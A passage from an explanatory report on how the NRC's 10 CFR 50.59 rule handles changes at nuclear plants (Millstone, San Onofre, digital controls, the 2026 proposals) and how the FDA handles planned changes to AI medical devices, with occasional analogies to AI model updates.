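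The NRC wrote in 1997 that the violations had no actual consequences for public health and safety, and in 1999 that starting the offloads early had no actual safety consequences. No accident occurred in which the plant's safety equipment was needed, but some of that equipment had been out of order or degraded for long periods, so Millstone had less protection than its documents described.

### What it cost to restore the match

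Unit 1 never ran again. The company closed it for economic reasons and certified the closure in July 1998. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that Unit 2 shut down in February 1996 over screens in its containment sump, and Unit 3 in March over a containment valve. In mid-1996 the NRC placed the site in a category of plants that needed its permission to restart. Unit 3 came back on 30 June 1998, after about 27 months. Unit 2 powered up in May 1999, after about 39 months, according to NEAC, Connecticut's nuclear advisory council.

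Before restarting, the company had to establish each plant's licensing basis and bring documents and equipment back into agreement with it. *Nuclear Engineering International* reports that this work took 300 people at each of Units 2 and 3 two years and cost more than $500 million, which would be about 240 times the fine. The magazine is the only source for the dollar figure and gives no breakdown. Over 1,200 person-years, the figure comes to more than $400,000 per person-year, so it probably covers more than salaries.

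NRC records support the scale of the effort, though not the sum. The agency also required an outside contractor to check the company's results. At Unit 2 this check took about 223,500 engineering-hours, more than a hundred person-years, and the NRC spent another 9,500 hours inspecting it (Travers, 1999, *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2*). The contractor confirmed 75 discrepancies with the design or licensing basis, none of which would have stopped a system from doing its job, and 521 minor errors. Those figures describe the plant after the company's own review, so they don't show how bad the mismatch was in 1996.

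### What the NRC found out about its own oversight

In November 1995, the NRC's chairman asked the staff why the agency had not caught the problem sooner. A task group reported in September 1996, and Thompson's paper then addressed the policy questions. The company's analysis had already found that Unit 1's safety analysis report had contained errors and omissions from the start, and that company staff did not fully understand how the licensing and design documents fitted together. The company's procedure for keeping the report up to date would have failed even if everyone had followed it exactly.

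The NRC inspects by sampling, and since the 1980s its inspectors had spent more time watching operations and less reading documents. The task group concluded that NRC staff generally did not review the companies' periodic summaries of changes or the updates to their safety analysis reports. Thompson accepted that this lack of emphasis had contributed to the poor state of the reports.

Millstone was not the only plant with this problem. When the NRC surveyed refueling at every plant, it found that nine sites with fifteen reactors had to change either their licensing basis or their practice. For three months in early 1996, inspectors compared plants with the matching parts of their safety analysis reports and found hundreds of discrepancies, most of which had little safety significance. Some arose from simple oversight. After Three Mile Island, some licences limited control room operators to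 eight-hour shifts. Much of the industry later moved to twelve-hour shifts, and staff at a few plants forgot that their licences still forbade them.

The NRC had considered a remedy before the scandal. In 1991 it sought companies to compile their whole licensing basis in one place as a trial, but none volunteered. The staff audited 14 plants, judged their existing record-keeping acceptable and advised against requiring companies to compile it. Even after Millstone, Thompson warned that such a requirement would probably fail the agency's test for new burdens, which requires a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. That objection is fair, because correcting a document doesn't by itself make a pump more reliable. But the test includes the cost of keeping records accurate and has no obvious way to include the costs that follow when records fail, as they did at Millstone.

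### Two faults and one rewrite

The staff had missed real departures from the licensing basis, and then proposed a reading of 50.59 that would also have caught trivial ones. Thompson's *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (1997) interpreted the rule's old wording, "may be increased", to include any change whose effect on probability was uncertain. Any rise in a calculated radiation dose above the figure in the safety analysis report also needed approval, and companies that followed the industry's more relaxed guide on doses risked enforcement action.

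If a company discovered that its plant differed from the report and didn't repair the difference at the first suitable opportunity, the staff would also treat the difference as a "de facto change" and require an evaluation. Suppose a report gives a valve ten seconds to close, and a test shows that it takes eleven. A company that left the valve alone would have to evaluate the extra second. If it couldn't rule out a higher chance of malfunction, it would need an amendment, and a plant that was already shut down could not restart until the company either got the amendment or fixed the valve. Inspectors were finding hundreds of discrepancies, so this approach could have led to many amendment requests over differences this small.

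In the same paper, Thompson conceded that the strict reading took no account of how much a change mattered to safety. He also thought companies that used the industry's guide were highly likely to identify the significant changes. The staff was defending the rule's wording against a practice it believed mostly worked, which was a good reason to change the wording. In March 1998 the commissioners told the staff to do so. The NRC published a proposal that October, received comments from 60 organizations and individuals, and issued the final rule in October 1999.

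The rewritten rule dealt thoroughly with the old rule's excessive strictness by allowing minimal increases and screening, but it did less to prevent drift between a plant and its safety report. Its definitions now cover the operator actions and response times that the analyses assume, so nobody could still argue that the time at which a crew starts moving fuel is only a scheduling detail. However, clearer definitions don't help people who never read the safety report, and the NRC had already found Millstone in violation under the old wording.

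The NRC told its inspectors to read the relevant parts of a plant's safety analysis report before each inspection and to check that the plant followed them. For 1997 and 1998, it also budgeted $4.5 million a year for 12 annual inspections in which teams that included outside design engineers would compare plants with their licensing basis.

One commenter on the proposed rule asked the NRC to limit it to changes that a company proposes, which would have exempted de facto changes. The commissioners declined in the 1999 preamble. They acknowledged that a company can't get prior approval for something that has already happened, but reasoned that the company is then proposing to change its safety analysis report to match the plant as found. If that change meets the rule's criteria for requiring approval, they said, the company needs the NRC's agreement before it can close the matter. They also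 kept their enforcement policy on de facto changes, so a company can still violate 50.59 without having decided to change anything.

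## San Onofre, 2009–2013: new steam generators installed without prior approval

At San Onofre, on the California coast near San Clemente, Southern California Edison applied 10 CFR 50.59 when it replaced four steam generators, whereas nobody had applied the rule when crews at Millstone departed from the safety analysis report. Edison screened and evaluated the replacement, wrote down its reasons and told the NRC of its plans three years in advance. NRC inspectors looked at the paperwork and raised no objection. One of the new generators leaked after 11 months of operation, and neither of the plant's two reactors ran again.

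### What Edison replaced

In a steam generator, hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin metal tubes, and the steam that forms around them drives the turbines. The tube walls separate the radioactive water from the steam, which leaves the containment building. If a tube breaks, the reactor loses cooling water and radioactivity can escape.

San Onofre's Units 2 and 3 each had two steam generators, about 65 feet tall. The tubes were made of Alloy 600, which corroded at many plants, and Edison expected the generators to wear out before the licences expired in 2022. In 2004 it hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build new ones, as part of a project expected to cost about $680 million. The new tubes were made of Alloy 690, which resists corrosion better but, according to the trade publication Utility Dive, transfers about 10% less heat. The new generators therefore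 needed more tubes, though they were the same height.

| | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes in each generator | 9,350 | 9,727 |
| Tube wall thickness | 0.048 inch | 0.0429 inch |
| Shape of the outer tubes | square bends | U-shaped bends |
| Supports at the bends | "batwings" and vertical strips | anti-vibration bars |
| Reactor water held | 1,895 cubic feet | 2,003 cubic feet |
| Steam pressure | 900 psi | 833 psi |

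These figures come from Edison's 2009 screening. Edison sent the screening and the evaluation to the NRC after the leak, in St. Onge's *Supplemental Document Submittal Regarding Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2013).

### How the change passed

Edison's engineers described the project as a "replacement in-kind" in fit, form and function. They listed the design functions of the tubes and their supports, including keeping vibration within acceptable levels, and concluded that the new generators would not harm any design function. In their explanation, they cited better materials, a newer engineering code and a larger heat-transfer surface, and called the changes to the tube bundle functional improvements, but they did not discuss vibration separately.

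The screening did identify changes to the methods of analysis described in the safety analysis report, so the project went on to evaluation. Edison marked the first seven criteria "N/A" and answered only the eighth, which covers methods. Most of its answer concerns software, since Mitsubishi had calculated stresses with the program ABAQUS and the report named ANSYS. Both programs had been run on sample problems, such as a thick-walled cylinder and a sphere, and their results agreed within 1%. Edison therefore did not consider in its written evaluation whether a tube had become more likely to fail, although replacing steam generators is one of the largest modifications a plant can make.

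The NRC did approve part of the project in advance. Its *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station, Units 2 and 3 Issuance of Amendments* (2009) changed the technical specifications that the new equipment affected. Edison had to plug a tube if a flaw reached 35% of the wall's thickness, down from 44%, and had to inspect every tube at the first refueling after the replacement. The amendments also set a new figure for peak containment pressure after an accident. The NRC's review covered these items but not the design of the tube supports.

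This division of labor was common. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), 53 of the 65 reactors with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, and six had done so after an amendment. The inquiry also found that reactors nationwide average about five evaluations a year and about 475 screenings, which companies leave out of their 24-month reports. Roughly 99 changes in 100 therefore go no further than screening, the quick first check.

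### The leak and its cause

Edison finished installing Unit 2's generators in April 2010 and Unit 3's in February 2011. On 31 January 2012, operators detected a leak in Unit 3 and shut the reactor down. Edison estimated that the release gave a member of the public a dose of about 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the yearly limit.

The tubes were in much worse condition than the size of the leak suggests. More than 100 tubes in Unit 3 were significantly worn where they had rubbed against each other. Eight failed pressure tests, which meant they could have broken in some accidents. Inspectors found the same kind of wear in two tubes in Unit 2, which was already shut down for refueling.

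The NRC staff's *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) traces the wear to fluid-elastic instability. When steam and water flow past a tube fast enough, the tube's movement changes the flow in a way that pushes the tube further, and the vibration grows instead of dying out. A first flaw can become a broken tube in days or months, which is too fast for periodic inspections to catch, so designers have to prevent the instability.

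Mitsubishi's design failed to keep the tubes stable for two reasons. First, its computer models miscalculated the flow outside the tubes, so the real generators had much less margin against instability than the models predicted. Second, the anti-vibration bars pressed too lightly on the tubes. A U-shaped tube between two flat bars can't easily swing sideways into them, but it can still flex within the plane of the U unless the bars grip it firmly. Designers in the United States and Japan had concentrated on the sideways motion, which is more likely, and assumed that controlling it would also control motion within the plane. San Onofre was the first known case of a steam generator in which that assumption proved wrong.

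In October 2012, Edison proposed restarting Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days. While the NRC was considering the proposal, one of its licensing boards ruled that the process for deciding on a restart amounted to a license amendment, which would have given opponents a right to a hearing. Edison announced on 7 June 2013 that it would close both reactors, and the NRC's commissioners later set the ruling aside as moot. A settlement left the utilities with more than $1.4 billion of the cost, according to Utility Dive. KPBS, San Diego's public broadcaster, put the cost to customers at $3.3 billion.

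### Criteria applied to a prediction

Dapas and colleagues conclude that the 50.59 evaluation had no bearing on the design error, because the rule "is not a process for verifying design adequacy". Separate quality-assurance rules require someone other than the original designer to verify a design. The NRC found that Edison had broken those rules by failing to verify the flow and vibration design. It rated the violation as having low-to-moderate safety significance for Unit 3 and very low significance for Unit 2, whose tubes had not leaked.

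This defence of the rule is correct, but the rule's main weakness is that the company judges the effects of a change from its own analysis. Mitsubishi's models predicted stable tubes, so Edison saw no harm to a design function, screened the hardware out of full evaluation and marked seven of the rule's criteria as not applicable. If the models had predicted the flow correctly, Edison would presumably have changed the design rather than ask the NRC to approve tubes that would wear through in a year. A company usually fixes a serious flaw it knows about and has no reason to seek approval for one it hasn't found, so the NRC mostly reviews changes whose drawbacks the company has already identified and is prepared to defend. An AI update that passes its developer's own tests can go wrong in the same way if the tests don't measure the behavior that fails.

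KPBS reported that Edison's managers knew by June 2006 of a possible design flaw that could cause tube wear, and did not mention it at an important meeting with the NRC that year. An NRC investigation closed in 2014 did not substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee had willfully given inspectors incomplete or inaccurate information about the project. Both can be true, since managers may have believed they had solved the problem. The eight criteria do not require a company to tell the NRC about doubts that its engineers raised and then settled.

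### Did Edison need an amendment?

The environmental group Friends of the Earth petitioned the NRC in June 2012 to make Edison apply for an amendment covering the new generators. Fairewinds argued in an analysis for the group that Edison had chosen the 50.59 route to avoid a more thorough review. Edison's purchasing documents support this claim, because they required the supplier to justify installing the generators under 50.59 without prior NRC approval.

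The NRC rejected the petition in *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (Dean, 2015). Dean, who headed the agency's reactor office, saw nothing improper in designing a change to fit the rule, as the industry's guide allows. That is a fair reading, and designing within approved limits is often safer. But Edison made the outcome of the evaluation a condition of the contract before the design existed, so the supplier, which did the calculations, had a commercial reason to find that the change met none of the criteria for requiring prior approval.

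Public debate often focused on whether the new generators were "like-for-like" replacements, as some press reports called them. Critics pointed out that they weren't. In the nuclear industry the term means an identical item from the same vendor, with the same design, materials and manufacturing process, which a company can install as maintenance without applying 50.59. The San Onofre generators didn't qualify, as Dapas and colleagues acknowledge, and Edison didn't claim that exemption. The differences therefore show that Edison had to apply the rule, which it did, but not that it needed an amendment. Edison's use of the phrase "replacement in-kind" in its screening is harder to excuse, because Edison was treating a similar purpose and shape as evidence of similar behavior.

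The stronger case for an amendment concerns methods of analysis. In 2012, NRC inspectors decided that Edison had wrongly treated its switch from ANSYS to ABAQUS as an adjustment to one method rather than a change to a different one. Edison therefore had to show that the NRC had approved ABAQUS for the intended use. The inspectors found Edison's written evaluation inadequate but called this a minor violation, because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would have needed approval.

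That conclusion looks weaker in light of later documents. The NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that the inspectors had relied on approvals for "similar" uses at other plants, although the rule requires approval for the "intended" use. Dean wrote in October 2015 that Edison had shown approval for the intended use. Six months later, in a notice to licensees, the NRC (2016) pointed out that Edison's examples included three research reports by contractors, which don't count as approval. It also stated that Edison had failed to identify at least 14 other changes of method that needed evaluation. The NRC did not inspect those, because the issue arose after the plant had closed.

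After interviews with 30 NRC employees and four current or former Edison employees, the Inspector General found "no assurance" that the agency had been right in 2009 to accept that no amendment was needed. The acting head of the reactor office told investigators that he couldn't determine whether one had been needed. Dean nevertheless upheld Edison's conclusion and declined further work that might have settled whether the gaps in Edison's paperwork hid a need for approval. The NRC's position is therefore best read as a decision not to pursue the question rather than as proof that Edison was right.

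It is unclear whether an amendment review would have caught the flaw. A former deputy administrator of the NRC's regional office told the Inspector General that Edison should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design. Elmo Collins, who had headed the same office, also thought approval unlikely, but both men were speaking after the tubes had failed. In 2009 the NRC's review guidance was vague about how closely to examine tube vibration, and the industry had no established method for predicting the motion that caused the damage. Reviewers who accepted the industry's assumption would have missed that problem too. They might have caught the flow error by recalculating the flow themselves, but a review limited to the change in stress software might not have covered it.

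### What the NRC changed

The 2015 review listed 17 actions and left the rule unchanged. The staff judged 50.59 adequate even for replacing large components. They planned training for inspectors and decided to withdraw the NRC's endorsement of one sentence in the industry's guide. Edison had quoted that sentence in its evaluation. It could be read as letting a company compare a new method with any previously accepted one, but the rule requires a comparison with the method in the company's safety analysis report. The staff added that correcting the sentence would not have exposed the design flaw.

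Another action concerned a weakness the NRC had already found after Millstone. Its project managers were supposed to review each update to a safety analysis report within 90 days. The Inspector General checked 21 recent updates and found that the managers had reviewed five on time and nine after more than a year. Over ten years, Edison submitted six updates for San Onofre, and the NRC documented reviews of two. The staff promised clearer instructions and training but did not increase the hours inspectors spend on 50.59.

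The most useful proposal applies to steam generators whether or not they need a license amendment. Reviewers would first check whether a design falls within the range of designs that have already worked, or is a justified extension of them. If it is neither, specialists would examine the calculations in detail. The staff's limited comparison with other plants suggested that flow conditions in the San Onofre generators were outside that range.

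A check for novelty can flag a design that the company believes is safe, which the eight criteria cannot do. But it would have to rely on features that reviewers can establish for themselves, such as dimensions and support layouts. Comparing San Onofre's predicted flow conditions with those at other plants would have meant using the numbers that Mitsubishi got wrong.

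## Digital controls and computer models: how the rule handles software

An error in a supplier's computer model helped cause the failure at San Onofre. Plants also use software in digital controls that start pumps, move valves and shut down the reactor. 10 CFR 50.59 covers both uses, but its tests for whether a change is small suit pumps and valves, which mostly fail one at a time and have long failure records. The NRC has spent years adapting the rule to digital controls, and in July 2026 it proposed new ways for companies to judge accident risk and replace their models.

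### One fault in every channel

Reactors rely on duplicate safety equipment. For example, a plant may have four separate channels that measure pressure and shut down when any two of them detect a dangerous value. If each channel fails once in a thousand demands and the failures are independent, the system fails only when at least three channels fail together, about four times in a billion demands. Now suppose the plant replaces the analog electronics with four computers that run the same program. If an unusual combination of readings makes the program freeze, all four freeze at once. Even if this happens once in 100,000 demands, the new system is about 2,500 times more likely to fail than the analog one.

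Analog channels can share faults too, as when a technician calibrates all four wrongly, so in a real comparison the difference between analog and digital systems would be smaller. But extra copies of a program give no protection against errors in that program. AI products have the same weakness, since a fault in a model's weights affects everyone who uses that model.

One software fault can disable every piece of equipment that runs the same program. Engineers call this a software common-cause failure, and it can meet the 50.59 criterion on malfunctions with a different result. Suppose the safety analysis report covers the loss of one of two cooling pumps, and the company gives both pumps the same digital controller. One fault could now stop both pumps. If the report doesn't cover the loss of both, the company needs a license amendment. Under a strict reading, most digital upgrades to duplicate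 safety equipment would need an amendment, because testing can't prove that a program has no faults.

In 2010 the NRC alerted the industry to a case at LaSalle, an Illinois plant that had installed digital controls for its control rods under 50.59. These rods absorb neutrons, so withdrawing them raises the reactor's power. The plant's analysis covered the mistaken withdrawal of a single rod, but a fault in the new system could withdraw several at once. Inspectors faulted the company's evaluation.

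In 2018, the NRC gave companies more flexibility with a supplement to its Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22, which lets them assess qualitatively how likely a shared software fault is. The assessment covers design features that prevent or limit such a fault, the quality of the development process and the equipment's operating record. If these together show that the likelihood is "sufficiently low", the company can treat the fault much as it treats other shared failures that the safety analysis report leaves out, such as maintenance errors. The NRC did not intend the supplement for full replacements of the systems that shut the reactor down or start emergency equipment.

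Appendix D to the industry's 50.59 guide, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, explains how to assess faults that a company can't dismiss in this way. The company works out how the fault would affect the accidents analyzed in the safety analysis report. If the assumptions behind those analyses still hold and the results stay within their limits, the malfunction does not count as having a different result, even if the equipment fails in a way it couldn't before.

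Both documents leave the decision to the licensee, and neither gives a number like the factor of two that companies use for hardware. The operating record is also weaker evidence for software than for a pump. Ten years of operation shows how fast a pump wears, but for a program it shows only that the program can handle the readings it happened to receive.

### Calculated risk as proof of a minimal increase

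The 2026 proposal came out of Executive Order 14300, in which the White House (2025) told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the rulemaking runs to 553 pages and also covers construction, siting, emergency planning and licence renewal. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million after discounting future savings at 7% a year.

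Companies now apply the two 50.59 criteria on likelihood mostly by engineering judgment. One part of the proposed package would let them use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists the chains of failures that could damage the reactor core and adds up their probabilities. The commissioners did not allow this when they revised the rule in 1999, but they thought the methods might one day be good enough.

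The model gives two main figures. Core damage frequency is the estimated chance per year that the core is seriously damaged. Large early release frequency is the chance of a big release of radioactive material before people nearby can get away. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent technical advisers, sets out the thresholds:

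| | Largest increase from one change | Limit on the plant's total |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, per reactor-year | less than 5 in 10 million | less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release, per reactor-year | less than 5 in 100 million | less than 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000, which is 8 in 100,000 below the limit. Each change may add up to 5 in 10 million, so the plant could make about 160 changes of that size before reaching the limit. Together they would raise the calculated frequency to almost five times its starting value, although each change added at most 2.5% of that value. A plant that starts at 5 in 100,000 has room for about 100 changes, and one that starts at 9 in 100,000 has room for about 20.

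Reactors average about five evaluations a year, according to the NRC's Inspector General. At that rate, a plant would take about 32 years to use up this allowance, even if all 160 evaluations used the full amount. Most changes would add far less, and some would reduce the risk. But 32 years is within the life of a plant, and the proposal would also let companies renew their licences for 40 years at a time instead of 20.

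The limit on the total still improves on current practice, because the industry's 10% allowance for accident frequency has no such limit. A plant that uses the new route would also have a running total, which an inspector could compare with the figure from ten years earlier.

The new route is also better at separating important changes from trivial ones. Suppose an accident is likely to happen once in a thousand years, and one such accident in ten thousand would damage the core. The accident then adds 1 in 10 million a year to the core damage frequency. A change that triples the accident's frequency adds another 2 in 10 million, which is within the new threshold, although the old industry guide allows an increase of only 10%. Now suppose a different accident contributes 1 in 100,000 a year. Raising its frequency by 10% adds 1 in a million, which is twice what the new threshold allows but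 acceptable under the old guide.

If the NRC replaced the old test with the new one, it would review the second change but not the first. The new test is more sensible, but it is voluntary, and the NRC states that it would not alter or impede current practice. A company could therefore use calculated risk for the first change and the old 10% allowance for the second, without needing approval for either.

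The risk model must fully cover the proposed change, and the NRC must already have accepted the model in an earlier application. The other six criteria stay as they are, so a digital upgrade that could cause a malfunction with a different result would still need an amendment, however small its calculated risk. This safeguard is useful because the likelihood of a shared software fault is one of the hardest figures to estimate in such a model.

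### Margins and layers that nobody has defined

A company that uses the new route would also have to maintain its safety margins and defence in depth. A safety margin is the gap between what equipment can withstand and what it would face in an accident. Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to a radioactive release. These conditions matter because a risk model may miss a source of risk. For example, if a company put the same software in two layers of protection, a model that treated the layers as independent would show no increase in risk.

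The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found that the draft guidance covers the risk model and its thresholds in detail but has little on how to judge safety margins and layers of defense. Under the guidance, a company would provide "documentation and justification" that it has maintained each of them, but the guidance does not describe what would count as failing to do so. Companies make the same judgments today when they apply for risk-based license amendments, and NRC staff check them. Under the proposal, nobody outside the company would check them before the change.

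The committee supports the proposal overall and has few concerns about the quality of the risk models, which outside experts have reviewed repeatedly over decades. It recommends that the NRC focus on margins and defence in depth in its early audits of changes that companies approve themselves, and that the staff adjust the guidance according to what they find.

That plan is reasonable if the NRC has the people to carry it out. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses at the agency and a White House budget proposal that would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". An audit of defence in depth needs such people because there is no number to check.

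The committee also noticed a gap in the rules for software quality. The NRC's quality-assurance requirements date from 1970 and do not explicitly address software. For plants that copy a design already in operation, the proposal offers an alternative set of requirements that would make companies document and control safety software throughout its life. But the requirement for digital controls covers only safety functions in the accidents the plant was designed for, so it would leave out controls with no direct role in those accidents, even if the plant relies on them as an extra layer of protection.

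### Changing the model without asking

The other proposed amendment concerns the criterion on methods of analysis, which requires approval for most changes that make the results less cautious. The NRC argues that this discourages companies from adopting better tools. A plant may still rely on decades-old calculations because replacing them, even with a more accurate method, would mean applying for a license amendment.

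Under the proposal, a company could set up a programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for its models. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, validation compares its predictions with measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far the predictions might be off. If the NRC approved the programme for a method, the company could then change that method without an amendment, as long as the new version met the programme's credibility standards. The checks would be stricter for models whose errors could do more harm. The advisory committee understands the scheme to cover models of low or medium risk.

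Today, for example, a company needs approval for a refined method that lowers the predicted peak pressure in a containment building from 45 to 40 pounds per square inch. Under an approved programme, it could adopt the method after showing that its predictions agree well enough with test data.

The NRC has a good argument. If the true peak is 40, the old method understated a margin that existed all along, and a regulator gains little by insisting on a worse prediction. But the inaccuracy of old methods also protected against effects nobody had thought of. In 1999 the commissioners allowed "only a small degree of flexibility" when a new method gave less cautious results, because they had just relaxed the other criteria. The 2026 proposal would relax both the likelihood criteria and the control of methods, and a plant could use both changes. The committee asked the staff to look for adverse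 interactions between parts of the package before making it final, and these two changes deserve that check.

Validation tests whether a model's predictions match reality, which the eight criteria do not. At San Onofre, measurements from comparable steam generators might have exposed the error in the flow calculation. They would have helped less with the vibration itself, which was the first known case of its kind. Edison's comparison of two stress programs on simple shapes was mostly verification, and it is weak evidence about thousands of thin tubes. Such a programme also cannot check a change that nobody has recognized as a change, and Edison overlooked at least 14 changes of method.

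The agency and its advisers disagree about who would benefit. The NRC expects the scheme to suit new reactor designs, whose models start with little data and could improve as the reactors operate. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thinks the scheme may be difficult to use for these designs, because a company can't validate a model against data it doesn't have. It expects the scheme to attract established suppliers, which have decades of tests. The committee is probably right about the first years of a new design, when its models are least certain and change most often.

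### What the states objected to

The attorneys general of Illinois, California and nine other states asked the NRC to withdraw the whole package (*Comments of the Attorneys General*, 2026). They argue that the agency is handing its own decisions to the companies it regulates. Under the proposal, an applicant would decide for itself which parts of a plant count as "construction" that needs a permit. Companies that copy an existing design would decide which equipment needs the strictest quality checks, and the NRC might stop inspecting their suppliers. The states want internal audits sent to the NRC for review and flexible rules reserved for companies with proven safety records.

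The states never mention 50.59, calculated core damage frequency or the programme for validating models. They mention San Onofre, but as a place where more than 1,650 tons of used fuel still have no permanent disposal site. Their silence on 50.59 doesn't mean they approve, because they had 45 days to comment on a proposal that overlapped with three others, the NRC refused every request for more time, and they wrote that they could not identify all their concerns in the time available. But their letter isn't evidence that they oppose the 50.59 amendments in particular. Its general argument applies only partly to those amendments, because 50.59 has always left the first decision to the company.

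Some of the states' evidence is more directly relevant to the rule than they say. In 2022 the NRC's Inspector General looked into counterfeit parts at nuclear plants. The agency's position was that companies' corrective action programmes track defective components, but three of the four companies sampled did not track counterfeit parts in them. The NRC had accepted the existence of these programmes as evidence that they were catching counterfeit parts.

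### Still a proposal

In early December 2026 the amendments were not yet in force, and the 1999 version of the rule still governed changes at operating plants. The executive order's 18-month deadline for final rules had passed in November. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026), updated on 1 September, gives 26 February 2027 as the planned date for the package that includes 50.59. Two weeks after that update, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the overhaul as a whole would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

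On 3 November the NRC published new rules for contested licensing hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes them as the most significant change to the agency's procedures since 2004. Contested license amendments will generally fall into a group that usually follows a 12-month schedule. The argument for letting companies avoid amendments is weaker if the new rules make them quicker.

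The advisers who raised the concern about margins will have a smaller role under a new rule. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule, published on 17 November, limits their committee to reviews the NRC considers legally required and ends its power to recommend a new rulemaking and receive a response within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The commissioners could still ask the committee for advice. If they kept to this timetable, the committee would lose its power to recommend rulemakings shortly before companies began approving changes under the new 50.59.

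### Approving the process that makes the changes

The NRC says its proposed treatment of models would change what it approves under the rule, shifting its attention from each model to the process a company uses to decide that a model is credible. It cites the Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models as the most prominent example of this approach. American regulators also already approve plans for future changes to some medical devices. The NRC would approve a separate process for each method of evaluation, because a process that suits a model of water flow might be useless for a model of fuel.

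This approach suits products that change often, because a regulator can approve a process once and let the company make many improvements without applying for each one. The regulator can also examine the tests before the company has a particular result to defend.

Approving a programme also changes what drift means. Under the current rule, the approved method is in the safety analysis report, and anyone can compare it with the method in use. The NRC writes that an approved programme would become "a new licensing basis", concerned with how a company selects and applies its methods. After ten updates, a plant's calculations might look nothing like those the regulator first examined, but the plant would still comply with its approval as long as it had followed the procedure each time. Inspectors would have to look for drift in how the company carries out the procedure, such as tests that engineers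 repeat out of habit after the model has changed too much for them to be useful. A record that every update passed would not reveal this, so the NRC would have to choose some updates and rerun the validation itself, using measurements the company had not used to build the model.

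## Medical devices: approving future AI changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, already sorts changes to AI products. By June 2026 its list of AI-enabled devices included 1,614 authorizations, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

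The FDA handles changes to medical devices in two ways. Under the older approach, the manufacturer examines each change as it comes up and submits the significant ones for review, much as a nuclear licensee does under 50.59. Under the newer one, the FDA approves a set of future changes together with the device.

### Sorting changes one at a time

About 96% of the listed authorizations came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device for sale. The manufacturer then needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use (the medical purpose it is sold for). The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks this test into questions.

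A change usually needs no submission if it only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the device to its cleared specification. In one of the FDA's examples, a laboratory instrument reads the barcode "12345%678" as "12345" and could attach a result to the wrong patient. The specification already covered invalid characters, so the company may fix the fault without a submission. Similarly, a nuclear plant may repair a weak pump without applying 50.59.

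For other changes, the manufacturer assesses whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, alters a safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance. If it does any of these, the manufacturer probably needs to make a new submission.

Suppose a surgical robot stops when its position sensors disagree by more than a set limit. The maker raises the limit to reduce false stops, and its analysis shows that the robot's movement stays within a safe tolerance. The FDA would still require a submission, because the maker has altered a safeguard against serious harm. If the same test applied to chatbots, a developer that loosened a safety filter to reduce false alarms would also have to make a submission.

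| | Nuclear rule | FDA's software guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What the company compares the change with | the safety analysis report, as updated | the device as last cleared |
| Small rises in likelihood | allowed, with figures in the industry's guide | no figures; if nobody can estimate the likelihood, the company considers only how severe the harm would be |
| Improvements | need approval only if they meet one of the eight criteria | need a submission if they are significant |
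| Changes to methods of analysis | have their own criterion | have no separate question, though heavily rewritten test scripts are a warning sign |

The first row matters most for drift. Under 50.59 the baseline moves with each change, so small increases can add up without approval. A device manufacturer has to compare every change with the version the FDA last cleared, and has to make a new submission when the cumulative effect becomes significant, even if the latest change is trivial.

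Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer that decides a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness has to submit it for review, even if every test goes well. If the manufacturer decides that no submission is needed, it has to reconsider when tests give unexpected results. The rule is strict for AI because companies usually retrain a diagnostic model to make it noticeably better at diagnosis, and the guidance counts an intended significant improvement as a reason to submit.

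### Approving a change before it exists

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed approving planned changes to AI devices in advance. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer may now submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

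FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA reissued it in August 2025, and that version is current. Its recommendations are not binding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes. A separate guidance on plans for all devices is still a draft.

The plan has three parts. In the first, the description of modifications, the company lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining the model on more data of the same kind, making the software work with another manufacturer's scanner, or tuning it for a patient group that was underrepresented in the original data. The company also states how often it expects to update the software and whether every customer will get the same version.

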